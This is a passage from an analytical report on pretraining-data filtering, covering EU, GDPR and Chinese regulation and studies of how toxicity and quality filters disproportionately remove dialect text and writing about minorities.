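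The rules on systemic risk probably don't require providers to prevent filters from making their models discriminate. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but the risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much simpler models can also misjudge a dialect.

### The bans on intimate images and abuse material

Two new prohibitions under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and the second covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

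Putting a system on the market for either purpose is now illegal. The harder case is a general image generator that some users misuse. Under the test that the European Parliament and Council of the EU added as Article 5(1a), providing such a system is illegal only if both of these conditions hold:

- The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the prohibited output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
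- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse.

Filtering can help a provider on both points. A generator trained without any nude images may be unable to produce a convincing nude of a user's colleague, in which case the output is no longer foreseeable and reproducible. Filtering also counts as a safeguard. Recital 12 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists data cleaning first among possible measures, which also include refusal training and output controls. In *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers of image, video and audio models to prioritise training data filtering, along with classifiers that check requests and results.

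Even so, the bans encourage filtering but do not require it. According to the recital, the bans should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability, so a company may keep nude images in its training data if its other safeguards work well enough. It may not keep images of child sexual abuse, because criminal law already prohibits possessing them.

Filtering also does not guarantee compliance. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the prohibited output, and a provider can demonstrate that only by testing the finished system. Even if the filter caught every abusive image, a model trained on pictures of naked adults and, separately, of clothed children might be able to combine the two.

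The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" probably makes filtering more valuable for open models. If the only safeguard is a separate program that checks each image, a user who downloads the software may be able to disable the check by changing a line or two. Retraining a filtered model on thousands of new images is a much larger modification, so a provider that filtered its data could argue that it isn't responsible for what users do after such retraining.

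The bans are narrower than the filters that developers are likely to use. For instance, they don't cover nude art that shows no identifiable person, or medical applications that have the patient's consent. But a nudity detector can't determine from an image whether the person consented, and it may be unable to determine whether they are identifiable. The easiest approach is to delete all nudity, including pictures that would help a model recognise a skin disease or read a mammogram. If someone later builds a medical device on that model, Article 10 may oblige them to replace those pictures.

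Penalties and timing also favour deletion, because a company risks a larger and earlier fine by deleting too little data than by deleting too much. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a newsletter on AI law, gives the maximum fine for breaching the bans as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's maximum for breaching Article 10 is €15 million or 3 percent, and nobody can incur that fine before December 2027.

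The bans have little direct effect on the text used to train language models, because they concern images, video, audio and similar material. They matter more for models that also train on images.

### Sensitive personal data

Privacy law affects text much more. The GDPR prohibits the use of special category data in principle, and web crawls contain a lot of it, such as forum posts about the writer's depression or news stories about a politician's religion. The GDPR makes an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but a developer can't easily tell who published what about whom. On a strict reading, the law already requires developers to keep much of this material out of their corpora.

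In November 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the prohibition for AI. The proposal is part of a second package, the data omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI and is not yet law. A working paper from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, identifies the new exception as Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR, with conditions in Article 9(5). In the Commission's version, a developer relying on the exception would have to do the following:

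1. Take measures to avoid collecting special category data in the first place.
2. Remove any that it nevertheless identifies in its training, validation or testing data, or in the model itself.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, protect the data so that the model doesn't use it to produce outputs and third parties can't obtain it.

The proposal therefore permits undetected special category data but requires developers to remove any they find. This gives developers a reason not to search thoroughly, although the duty to avoid collecting such data limits how little they could search. The exception in the third step would probably matter most for finished models, because removing a fact from one may require retraining it.

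Removal can make a corpus less representative because people mention some characteristics much more than others. Few people write that they are healthy, heterosexual or part of the ethnic majority, while those who are ill, gay or from a minority mention it more often because it affects what happens to them. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that information revealing sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of someone's partner, is also special category data. By that logic, a man reveals his sexual orientation whether he mentions a wife or a husband, but a program that looks for sensitive topics would probably flag only the mention of a husband.

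In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 personal web pages, gay writers wrote 5,000. A detector flags 40 percent of their pages and 2 percent of everyone else's. If the developer deletes every flagged page, it removes 2,000 pages by gay writers and 1,900 by others, and the gay writers' share falls from 5 percent to 3.1 percent. These figures understate the loss, because most of the gay writers' remaining pages never mention that the writer is gay. A model trained on them would learn little about how gay people describe their families, illnesses or working lives.

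A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model might need to fill the gap with the kind of data that the removal duty excludes. The permission in Article 4a could help, but it ends once the company has corrected the bias.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on the data omnibus on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, reports that they want to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest". This existing ground in Article 6 of the GDPR does not require consent, but a company must weigh its interests against people's rights. People could object to the use of their data. The member states also declined, at least formally, to adopt the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, but they want new rules on pseudonymisation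 that make training easier.

Legitimate interest doesn't by itself lift the prohibition on special category data, so the exception in Article 9 matters separately. According to Rudl, the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions can begin to negotiate a final text only after that.

The privacy authorities don't oppose training on personal data as such. Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service, reported in April that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported a new GDPR article on legitimate interest for AI, provided that it came with safeguards. The member states opposed the article at that stage. An early compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) describes the amendments as preserving the same level of data protection. Rudl reports that trade unions, consumer organisations and civil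 society groups have called the package a historic setback for digital rights, while business has welcomed the plans to deregulate.

Developers' best argument for the exception is that no detector can find every sensitive statement in trillions of words, so a strict prohibition could make almost any model trained on the web unlawful. The best argument for a strong removal duty is that someone who described an illness in a support forum never agreed to let a company train a model on that post. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither addresses whether the remaining text still represents the people who wrote most openly about themselves.

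### China: deletion and diversity in the same rules

China expressly regulates pretraining data, and its rules require developers both to remove data and to make what they use diverse. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to improve the quality of training data and to increase its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Article 4 requires them to take steps to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, faith, region, sex, age and health, when they select training data. It also prohibits a long list of content, including the promotion of terrorism and anything that harms the nation's image.

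The *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* would have required providers to "be able to ensure" that data was accurate, objective and diverse. The final measures require effort rather than a guaranteed result, much as Article 10 of the AI Act does for errors and completeness. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the government also dropped a sentence making providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources, although Article 7 of the final measures still requires the sources to be lawful.

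Two national standards in force since 1 November 2025 add the details. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, and the agency's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers only training data. Both have the prefix GB/T, which marks a recommended standard, but they are probably harder to ignore than that label suggests, because the first is meant to support the official registration of services that can influence public opinion. However, the introduction to the first standard's English translation expresses doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

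The basic standard commands filtering, with numbers attached:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | Test a random sample, and don't collect if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy |
| After collecting | Test again, and don't train on the source if it exceeds 5 percent |
| Before training | Filter all the data, for example with keywords, classifiers or manual checks |
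| Assessment by hand | At least 96 percent of 4,000 or more randomly chosen items must be acceptable |
| Assessment by software | At least 98 percent of a sample of 10 percent or more of the data must be acceptable |

A source can be a website, a company that supplies data or a whole open dataset, so the 5 percent limit can force a provider to discard a lot of acceptable data. If 6 percent of a forum's posts fail the test, the provider must also discard the 94 percent that pass.

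The final assessments give providers more choice in how strictly they filter. The invented example of thresholds near the start of this report had 1,000 documents, of which 50 were harmful, exactly the 5 percent that the standard allows in a source. With the threshold at 0.9, the filter keeps 975 documents, 30 of them harmful, so 96.9 percent are acceptable. If both assessments detect harm perfectly, the data passes the one done by hand but fails the one done by software. At 0.5, the filter deletes 60 harmless documents, and the data passes both assessments because 98.9 percent of what remains is acceptable. The provider doesn't need to lower the threshold to 0.2, which would delete 240 harmless documents, but the data would still pass if it did, because these assessments don't count harmless deletions.

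#### What counts as illegal or unhealthy

The basic standard defines "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly through 29 types of risk in four groups:

- **Violations of "socialist core values"**: These include subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false and harmful information, and harm to the national image.
- **Discrimination**: The standard lists eight grounds, such as ethnicity, belief, gender and health, and adds a general category for others.
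- **Commercial violations**: Examples are infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets.
- **Violations of other people's rights**: This group includes defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to physical or mental health.

The draft data standard covers much more than an ordinary toxicity filter, and part of what it covers is political. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a note that the standard's idea of safety extends to censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A truthful report about an official's corruption could count as harm to the national image, and deleting it would make the corpus less accurate and less diverse in the ordinary sense of those words.

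The standards largely avoid this conflict because they define diversity narrowly. A provider needs several sources for each language it uses and for each type of data, such as text or images. It must combine any foreign data with a reasonable proportion of domestic data. An assessor checks the provider's written policies and counts the sources. Nobody has to check whether the sources cover different regions, ages or opinions. In practice, deletion takes priority, because a provider can delete everything on the list and still meet the diversity requirement with what remains.

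The State Administration for Market Regulation's data standard also requires each source to supply at least 1 percent of its type of data, presumably to stop providers from adding a tiny second source for show. If each website counted as a source, a provider could use at most 100 sites per language, and no small community's site could qualify. The rule only makes sense if a large crawl counts as one source, but then the 5 percent limit would apply to the whole crawl and would no longer exclude its worst sites.

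Other requirements discourage excessive deletion, at least indirectly. Under the basic standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that try to elicit illegal content, and must answer all others. Providers must test this with at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health. A model whose training data contained nothing on these subjects would struggle to give useful answers. But the requirement doesn't guarantee a range of views, because accuracy under the standard depends partly on agreement with "mainstream perception".

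The data standard also requires providers to assess each language separately and to build separate keyword lists and classifiers for it. It recommends that they adapt their filtering to each language's grammar and context. These provisions are more specific than anything in Article 10, and they should reduce the errors that occur when a filter designed for one language is used on another. However, the standard doesn't require providers to include any particular minority language, and it doesn't mention dialects.

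## What filters do to minority dialects and to writing about minorities

A filter can reduce a group's presence in a corpus by removing text its members wrote or text anyone wrote about them. A Black teenager's post about a basketball game is an example of the first kind, and a newspaper report on a same-sex marriage bill is an example of the second. A model trained on little text in a dialect may misinterpret people who write in it, while a model trained on little text about transgender people may lack information about their medical care or legal rights, even if it interprets their messages correctly.

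Text about a group is easier to find than text by a group, because researchers can search for words such as "lesbian" or for the names of people whose gender is on record. Web pages rarely identify their authors, so most studies of text by a group use dialect as a rough substitute for identity. They most often study African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak and that some papers call African American Language. Its grammar differs from that of standard English. For instance, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually, and "he running" omits "is".

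Almost all the dialect figures below depend on one classifier, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They built it from about 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates how likely a text is to be African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or something else. It makes many mistakes on web pages, which limits how reliable the figures are.

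### Why removal rates differ between groups

Some words mean different things in different communities. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored the dialect version as 95 percent toxic and the standard version as 6 percent. Members of a group may also use a former insult, such as "queer", for themselves. A blocklist can't distinguish these uses from insults, and a classifier can do so only if the two were labelled differently in its training data.

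The labels used to train toxicity classifiers come from people who usually see a comment without context and may not know the dialect, and the classifiers learn their mistakes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) describes a related problem with text about minorities. Much real abuse targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are common in the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of abuse.

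Quality filters can produce unequal results even without labels for offensive content, because they favour writing that resembles a reference text, and some people's writing resembles it more than others'. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines who writes the usual reference texts. Women and rural people have long been underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users recommended, 1 percent of the websites supply 75 percent of the documents, and the top sources are large British and American news outlets. In 2016, most Reddit users were men, and most were under 30.

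### Bias in hate speech labels

Sap and colleagues measured the labelling problem by running the dialect classifier over two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. In the smaller collection, a tweet's probability of being African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger one, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

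They then trained a detector on each collection. The detector trained on the smaller collection wrongly classified 46.3 percent of inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of inoffensive White-aligned tweets. The other detector wrongly classified 26.0 percent of the dialect tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of the White-aligned tweets. These figures probably understate the gap, because the calculation assumes that the human labels are correct. If a labeller marked a harmless dialect tweet as offensive and the detector did the same, the detector's classification counts as correct.

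The researchers also tested the detectors on tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, which avoids the need for the dialect classifier. The detector trained on the smaller collection was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which the researchers state but don't test.

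An experiment with 1,351 tweets suggested that better instructions to raters could help. Raters saw the tweet alone, the tweet with its likely dialect, or the tweet with a prompt to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), the average rating of whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either addition. The researchers acknowledge that some of the fall may come from raters not wanting to seem prejudiced.

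Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the test on five Twitter datasets and found systematic bias in all of them. Davidson and Weber were also criticising their own data, since they had helped to create the smaller of the two datasets that Sap and colleagues examined.

None of these detectors was used to filter a pretraining corpus. The studies are relevant because toxicity filters learn from similar labelled comments, but their results can't be used to work out how much dialect text a particular corpus lost.

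### C4 and the 42 percent figure

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated Google's C4 corpus with and without the Shutterstock blocklist to measure how much the list removed. It cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 30 million, or 7.6 percent.

Researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 documents that the filter had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary to see what they were about. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, health, law and politics.

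The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of any other identity, including race and ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22 percent of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The rest were the kind of document the list was meant to remove. But the list also removed ordinary writing about same-sex marriage and dating, which a model needs if it is to associate gay people with anything besides pornography.

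The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents that the classifier identified as African American English and 32 percent of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of the White-aligned documents and 7.2 percent of the rest. After filtering, the classifier labelled 97.8 percent of C4 as White-aligned and 0.07 percent as African American English.

### From removal rates to shares

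Suppose a group wrote a share p of the documents before filtering. The filter removes a fraction a of the group's documents and a fraction b of everyone else's. The group keeps p(1 − a), everyone else keeps (1 − p)(1 − b), and the group's new share is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Take p = 1 percent with the rates for African American English and White-aligned English in C4, so that a = 42 percent and b = 6.2 percent. The group keeps 0.01 × 0.58 = 0.0058 of the original corpus and everyone else keeps 0.99 × 0.938 = 0.9286. The new share is 0.0058 / 0.9344, or about 0.62 percent. The same calculation for each variety in turn, with b still at 6.2 percent, gives:

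| Variety | Removal rate in C4 | Share after filtering, from 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.62% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.73% |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99% |

If a filter removes a fraction a of a dialect's text and a fraction b of everything else, a dialect with a small initial share p ends up with a share of about p × (1 − a) / (1 − b). The new share therefore depends on the ratio of the two survival rates, not on how much the filter removes overall. A strict quality filter that deleted 50 percent of a dialect and 47 percent of everything else would reduce the dialect's share by only about 6 percent, from 1 percent to 0.94 percent, yet it would delete more of the dialect than C4's blocklist did. A report needs both figures, because the change in share doesn't show the size of this loss, and the dialect's removal rate alone doesn't show whether the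 filter treats it differently from other text.

The effects of filters also compound. If a second filter deleted the remaining text at the same rates as the first, the share in the example would fall again, from 0.62 to 0.38 percent. Real filters overlap in what they delete, so the second would usually delete less.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports 447,032 African American English documents in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The blocklist therefore removed 37 percent of these documents, somewhat below the 42 percent that Dodge and colleagues reported, and reduced their share of the corpus from 0.113 to 0.077 percent. Both teams used the same dialect classifier, so the similarity of their results is not evidence that the classifier is accurate.

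*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studies a filter for image generators' training data that keeps a picture only if OpenAI's CLIP model scores its caption as a close enough match. The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. The paper uses the term "exclusion amplification" for what happens when a filter removes more from groups that were already scarce. The filter also let through a lot of sexually explicit material that an earlier filter should have caught.

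### Quality filters and social background

OpenAI never released the quality filter it used for GPT-3, so Gururangan and colleagues built a replica from the published description. To get writing of one kind by people from different backgrounds, they collected 910,000 student newspaper articles from 1,410 US high schools. They also looked up each school's size and how wealthy, educated and rural its area was.

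Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. The average quality score was about 1 percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, and also where the percentage of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. But the effects add up. Based on the study's coefficients, a school in an entirely urban county would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county if its area also had homes worth four times as much and 60 percent of adults with degrees instead of 20 percent.

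Still, these factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects on individual articles. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. A filter with these tendencies can treat students unequally by class or region without detecting either, because students in different places write about different things in different styles. The sample was also limited to schools that used one particular website template.

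The replica's scores also had little to do with ordinary measures of quality. They were no higher for reliable news outlets than for unreliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, they correlated at just 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended mainly on which question the candidate had answered. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. A developer could defend unequal removal more easily if the filter selected for accuracy or skill.

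*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tests filters on a much broader sample than school newspapers. The researchers gathered 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and extracted what the owners said about their work, interests and location. They left out race and gender because few pages state them. They then ran ten quality and language filters over another page from each site.

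Topic again mattered most. A filter that rewards pages popular on Reddit ranked 43 percent of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31 percent of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

The geographical differences came mostly from filters meant only to keep English text. When set to remove the lowest-scoring pages, one of these filters, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Topic explains some of this gap, because 29 percent of the Eastern Asian sites sold equipment and similar products, and product lists score badly everywhere. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on every language filter.

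The study found two explanations in the pages. The filters sometimes mistook English for another language when it contained many foreign names, and they penalised pages that actually used more than one language. If someone in Taipei writes every paragraph in both English and Chinese, the filters can therefore remove the English too. The true gap may be larger, since the study began with pages that one language filter had already accepted.

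Almost every filter scored individuals' pages higher than organisations', even within the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editing. One set of rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'. Also contrary to their expectations, the researchers found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output. So quality filters do treat people unequally, but they don't simply favour the rich and powerful.

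### African American English in newer corpora

C4 dates from 2019, and most developers have since moved to classifiers. Deas and colleagues looked for African American English in 12 open corpora, including several much newer ones. Its share ranged from 0.0009 percent of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18 percent in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. Dolma had 0.12 percent.

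The team also tested 16 filters on pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen scored African American English lower than White-aligned English, so they were more likely to remove it. Two of the exceptions used Wikipedia as part of their reference text, which doesn't fit well with the idea that privileged reference texts always disadvantage the dialect. This suggests that the details of each classifier matter as much as the source of its examples.

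These comparisons give average scores, not removal rates, so they can't be used in the share formula. Length may also explain some of the gap, because several quality filters are known to score longer pages higher, and the African American English pages averaged 510 units of text while the White-aligned pages averaged 785.

The dialect classifier is the more serious problem. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found identifiable features of the dialect in only 44.7 percent of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23.0 percent of those above 0.9, so the classifier was less reliable when it gave a higher probability. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

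This casts some doubt on the 42 percent figure. If many of the documents that Dodge and colleagues counted as African American English were pages of search terms, the blocklist may have been deleting spam. The direction of the finding is still believable, because Sap and colleagues found a similar bias using self-reported race and because the blocklist contains words that speakers of the dialect use innocently. But the exact number is too uncertain to cite in a legal document.

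Deas and colleagues found similar evidence with a second program that looks for grammar instead of vocabulary. The blocklist made all 17 of the dialect's grammatical features rarer in C4. The missing "is" in phrases like "he running" had been the most common feature but became much less prominent. Speakers vary by region and class in how often they use such features, so the filter probably affects some, such as Southern and working-class speakers, more than others.

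#### What survives the filter

Even the text that remains after filtering may be a poor guide to how people speak. In the filtered version of C4, the three readers judged that 51 percent of the texts with features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by humans, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12 percent of the documents overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are real African American English, but a model that learned the dialect mainly from lyrics would be poorly prepared for everyday speech, such as a patient describing a headache.

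The blocklist helped somewhat, since the readers considered a larger proportion of the unfiltered texts inappropriate or stereotyped. They still judged 24.5 percent of the filtered texts to reinforce stereotypes, but this figure is unreliable because they agreed so little about which texts did. More text would therefore not necessarily improve representation.

Natural speech is scarce partly because the web contains few transcripts of real conversations. Most of the 16 filters scored such transcripts higher than lyrics or tweets. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering. If so, a developer could remove every biased filter and still have very little everyday African American English in the training data.

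Some newer safety filters may also handle the dialect better. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used an automatic translator to turn 17,495 passages of African American English into standard English, and the translator's safety filter blocked only ten, mainly for sexual content involving minors or violent insults. That filter screens a model's work rather than a corpus, and there is no comparable figure for standard English, but such a low rate suggests that the filter does not reject the dialect wholesale.

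### Writing about women, transgender people and regions

The studies of text about groups do not use the dialect classifier, but they have other problems. Stranisci and Hardmeier also broke down the overall removal rates given near the start of this report by the gender and origin of the people mentioned. They identified these people through Wikidata, a public database, so their results concern people prominent enough to have an entry. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and from some minorities in Western countries.

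| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

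The blocklist and Dolma's classifier removed mentions of women about two to three times as often as mentions of men, but quality filters removed more mentions of men. Women made up 21.5 percent of mentions before filtering. By the share formula, the blocklist would lower that to 21.2 percent, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7 percent. On these figures, toxicity filters barely change women's share of mentions.

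Filters could still change how the training data portrays the people it describes. Among the Western women in the sample, the toxicity filters and blocklists removed text about pornographic actors most often, although that wasn't one of the most common occupations. A developer may want to delete pornography, but a filter that works by vocabulary will also delete an interview in which a performer describes her working conditions.

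#### The June 2026 audit

The researchers followed this up with a larger audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). It tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen requests and answers while a chatbot is in use. The researchers searched web text for mentions of gender and regional origin. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people (those who aren't transgender). It flagged 61.4 percent of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men.

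The audit calculated these percentages only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They measure the share of those sentences that each filter caught, not the chance that a filter removes a sentence about a transgender person. They therefore can't be compared directly with the lower figures of 2 to 4 percent given earlier.

The difference can be misleading, as a hypothetical case shows. Out of 10,000 sentences about transgender people, the four filters together flag 100, and the Shutterstock list accounts for 77 of these. Out of 10,000 about cisgender people, they flag 400, and the list accounts for 194. The audit's method would give 77 percent for transgender people and 48.5 percent for cisgender people, even though the list removed 0.77 percent of all the sentences about transgender people and 1.94 percent of those about cisgender people. In reality, the list may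 well remove a larger share of the sentences about transgender people. The earlier benchmark, which did start from all the sentences, confirms that the list removes more of those about women, but the audit alone can't show whether the same is true for transgender people.

The audit's own figures contradict its conclusion that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Dolma's classifier flagged 20.5 percent of the transgender mentions and 23.0 percent of the cisgender ones. Hatebase, a blocklist of slurs, also flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones. Mostly the Shutterstock list and the guardrails over-flagged marginalised groups.

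The most extreme result concerns Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences mentioning people from there, while Hatebase flagged 0.2 percent and Dolma's classifier 8.1 percent. The audit does not explain this gap. It would be unsurprising if most of the sentences contained the same few sexual words or came from nearly identical pages on adult sites, so the result does not by itself show that filters erase Central Americans from pretraining data.

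Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged, including a description of a film whose characters include a "baby dyke" and a drag queen modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. But the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, where a filter is most likely to be wrong. They also acknowledge that two readers from one university can't represent everyone whom a filter might harm. The 88.5 percent figure is good evidence that filters make many mistakes in difficult cases, but it isn't an error rate for filtering as a whole.

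### Does losing the text make models worse?

A model trained on less of a dialect will presumably handle it worse. Dodge and colleagues call poor performance on text from and about minorities a "direct consequence" of removing that text, but they didn't train a model to test this. Gururangan, Lucy, Deas, Stranisci and their colleagues didn't either. They measured filters or corpora.

Xu and colleagues tested a model itself, applying four methods of making output less toxic to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method trained it further on non-toxic comments, two steered it away from toxic words as it generated text, and the fourth generated ten answers and picked the least toxic. The researchers then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. To compare dialects fairly, they used harmless tweets in African American English and White-aligned versions with the same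 meaning.

All the methods that change the model's predictions hurt it more on African American English and on tweets that mention minorities than on White-aligned English. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets mentioning identities such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, whose strength can be adjusted, GPT-2's perplexity on African American English started at about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English and rose to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. Human raters also found that the detoxified models changed the subject more often when a prompt was in the dialect.

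This is causal evidence that biased toxicity labels can damage a model's handling of a dialect, because the same model served as its own comparison. But none of the methods removes documents before pretraining. The closest is further training on non-toxic comments, which makes a model forget things it already knew. A model that never saw the excluded text might behave differently. GPT-2 was also very small by current standards, and the 400-fold figure comes from a steering method at an extreme setting.

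*The Dialect Tax* (2026) suggests that filters are only part of the problem. It uses pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in a dialect. Current models identified the paired texts as equivalent but still did worse on the dialect versions. The paper reports differences at every stage it examined, including tokenization, the step that splits text into pieces for the model to read. Replacing the usual tokenizer with one that works letter by letter didn't close the gap in accuracy. In post-training, the models that score answers sometimes gave lower scores to full passages in dialect, although they scored isolated African American English words higher than standard ones.

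If the disadvantage builds up in this way, restoring the deleted text would probably help somewhat but wouldn't be enough. Studies of finished models can't separate the filter's effect from other causes. For example, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compares how Llama, Gemma and GPT models use the dialect with how it is used in tweets and in interviews of 272 native speakers. The comparison can show that a model uses a feature too little or in the wrong places, but the cause could be the filter, the lack of natural speech on the web or the later training.

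A small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. If African American English had the same 0.077 percent share of a 10-trillion-token corpus as it has of C4, that would be 7.7 billion tokens, assuming documents of average length. Even if less than half of this is really the dialect, as the readers' judgements suggest, a few billion tokens would remain. The share alone isn't enough to tell whether a large model would learn the dialect's grammar well from this text and gain little from another billion tokens, or would learn mostly lyrics and advertising.

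A direct test would be to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered data and compare the two versions on matched texts in dialect and standard English. The test would also need a third version, trained on a corpus with the same amount of text deleted at random, to separate the effect of losing dialect from that of losing data in general. This would be expensive for a very large model but feasible for a small one.

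*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) covers part of that experiment, without the dialect tests. It compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered web text. With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered pool gave the best results, even though it contained more junk. The largest model had a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. If the result holds for commercial models, developers could keep much more informal writing with little loss of general performance.

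### Languages other than English

There is very little evidence outside English. Lucy and colleagues found geographical differences, but only among pages in English, and Dodge and colleagues warn that many of their analyses may not apply to other languages. Deas and colleagues found text in Hawaiian Creole that resembled African American English closely enough for the classifier to mislabel it, which suggests that an English tool might do badly at sorting the varieties of a language it was never built for.

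*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) examined whether strict quality filtering is worthwhile for German, which has less text available. It found that several passes over a small, carefully filtered set consistently beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one. This differs from the English result above but doesn't strictly conflict with it, since unfiltered English text gave better results only with a large pool and long training.

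The German researchers think their approach could in principle work in other languages, because their filters select for coherence, density of facts and educational clarity, which aren't specific to German. That argument is weaker for dialects. Bavarian or Swiss German appears mostly in chats, comments and jokes, which rarely score well on educational clarity, and the study's conclusions don't distinguish between varieties of German. If strict filtering helps most where text is scarce, developers have the strongest incentive to filter hard in smaller languages, where minority dialects have the least text to begin with.

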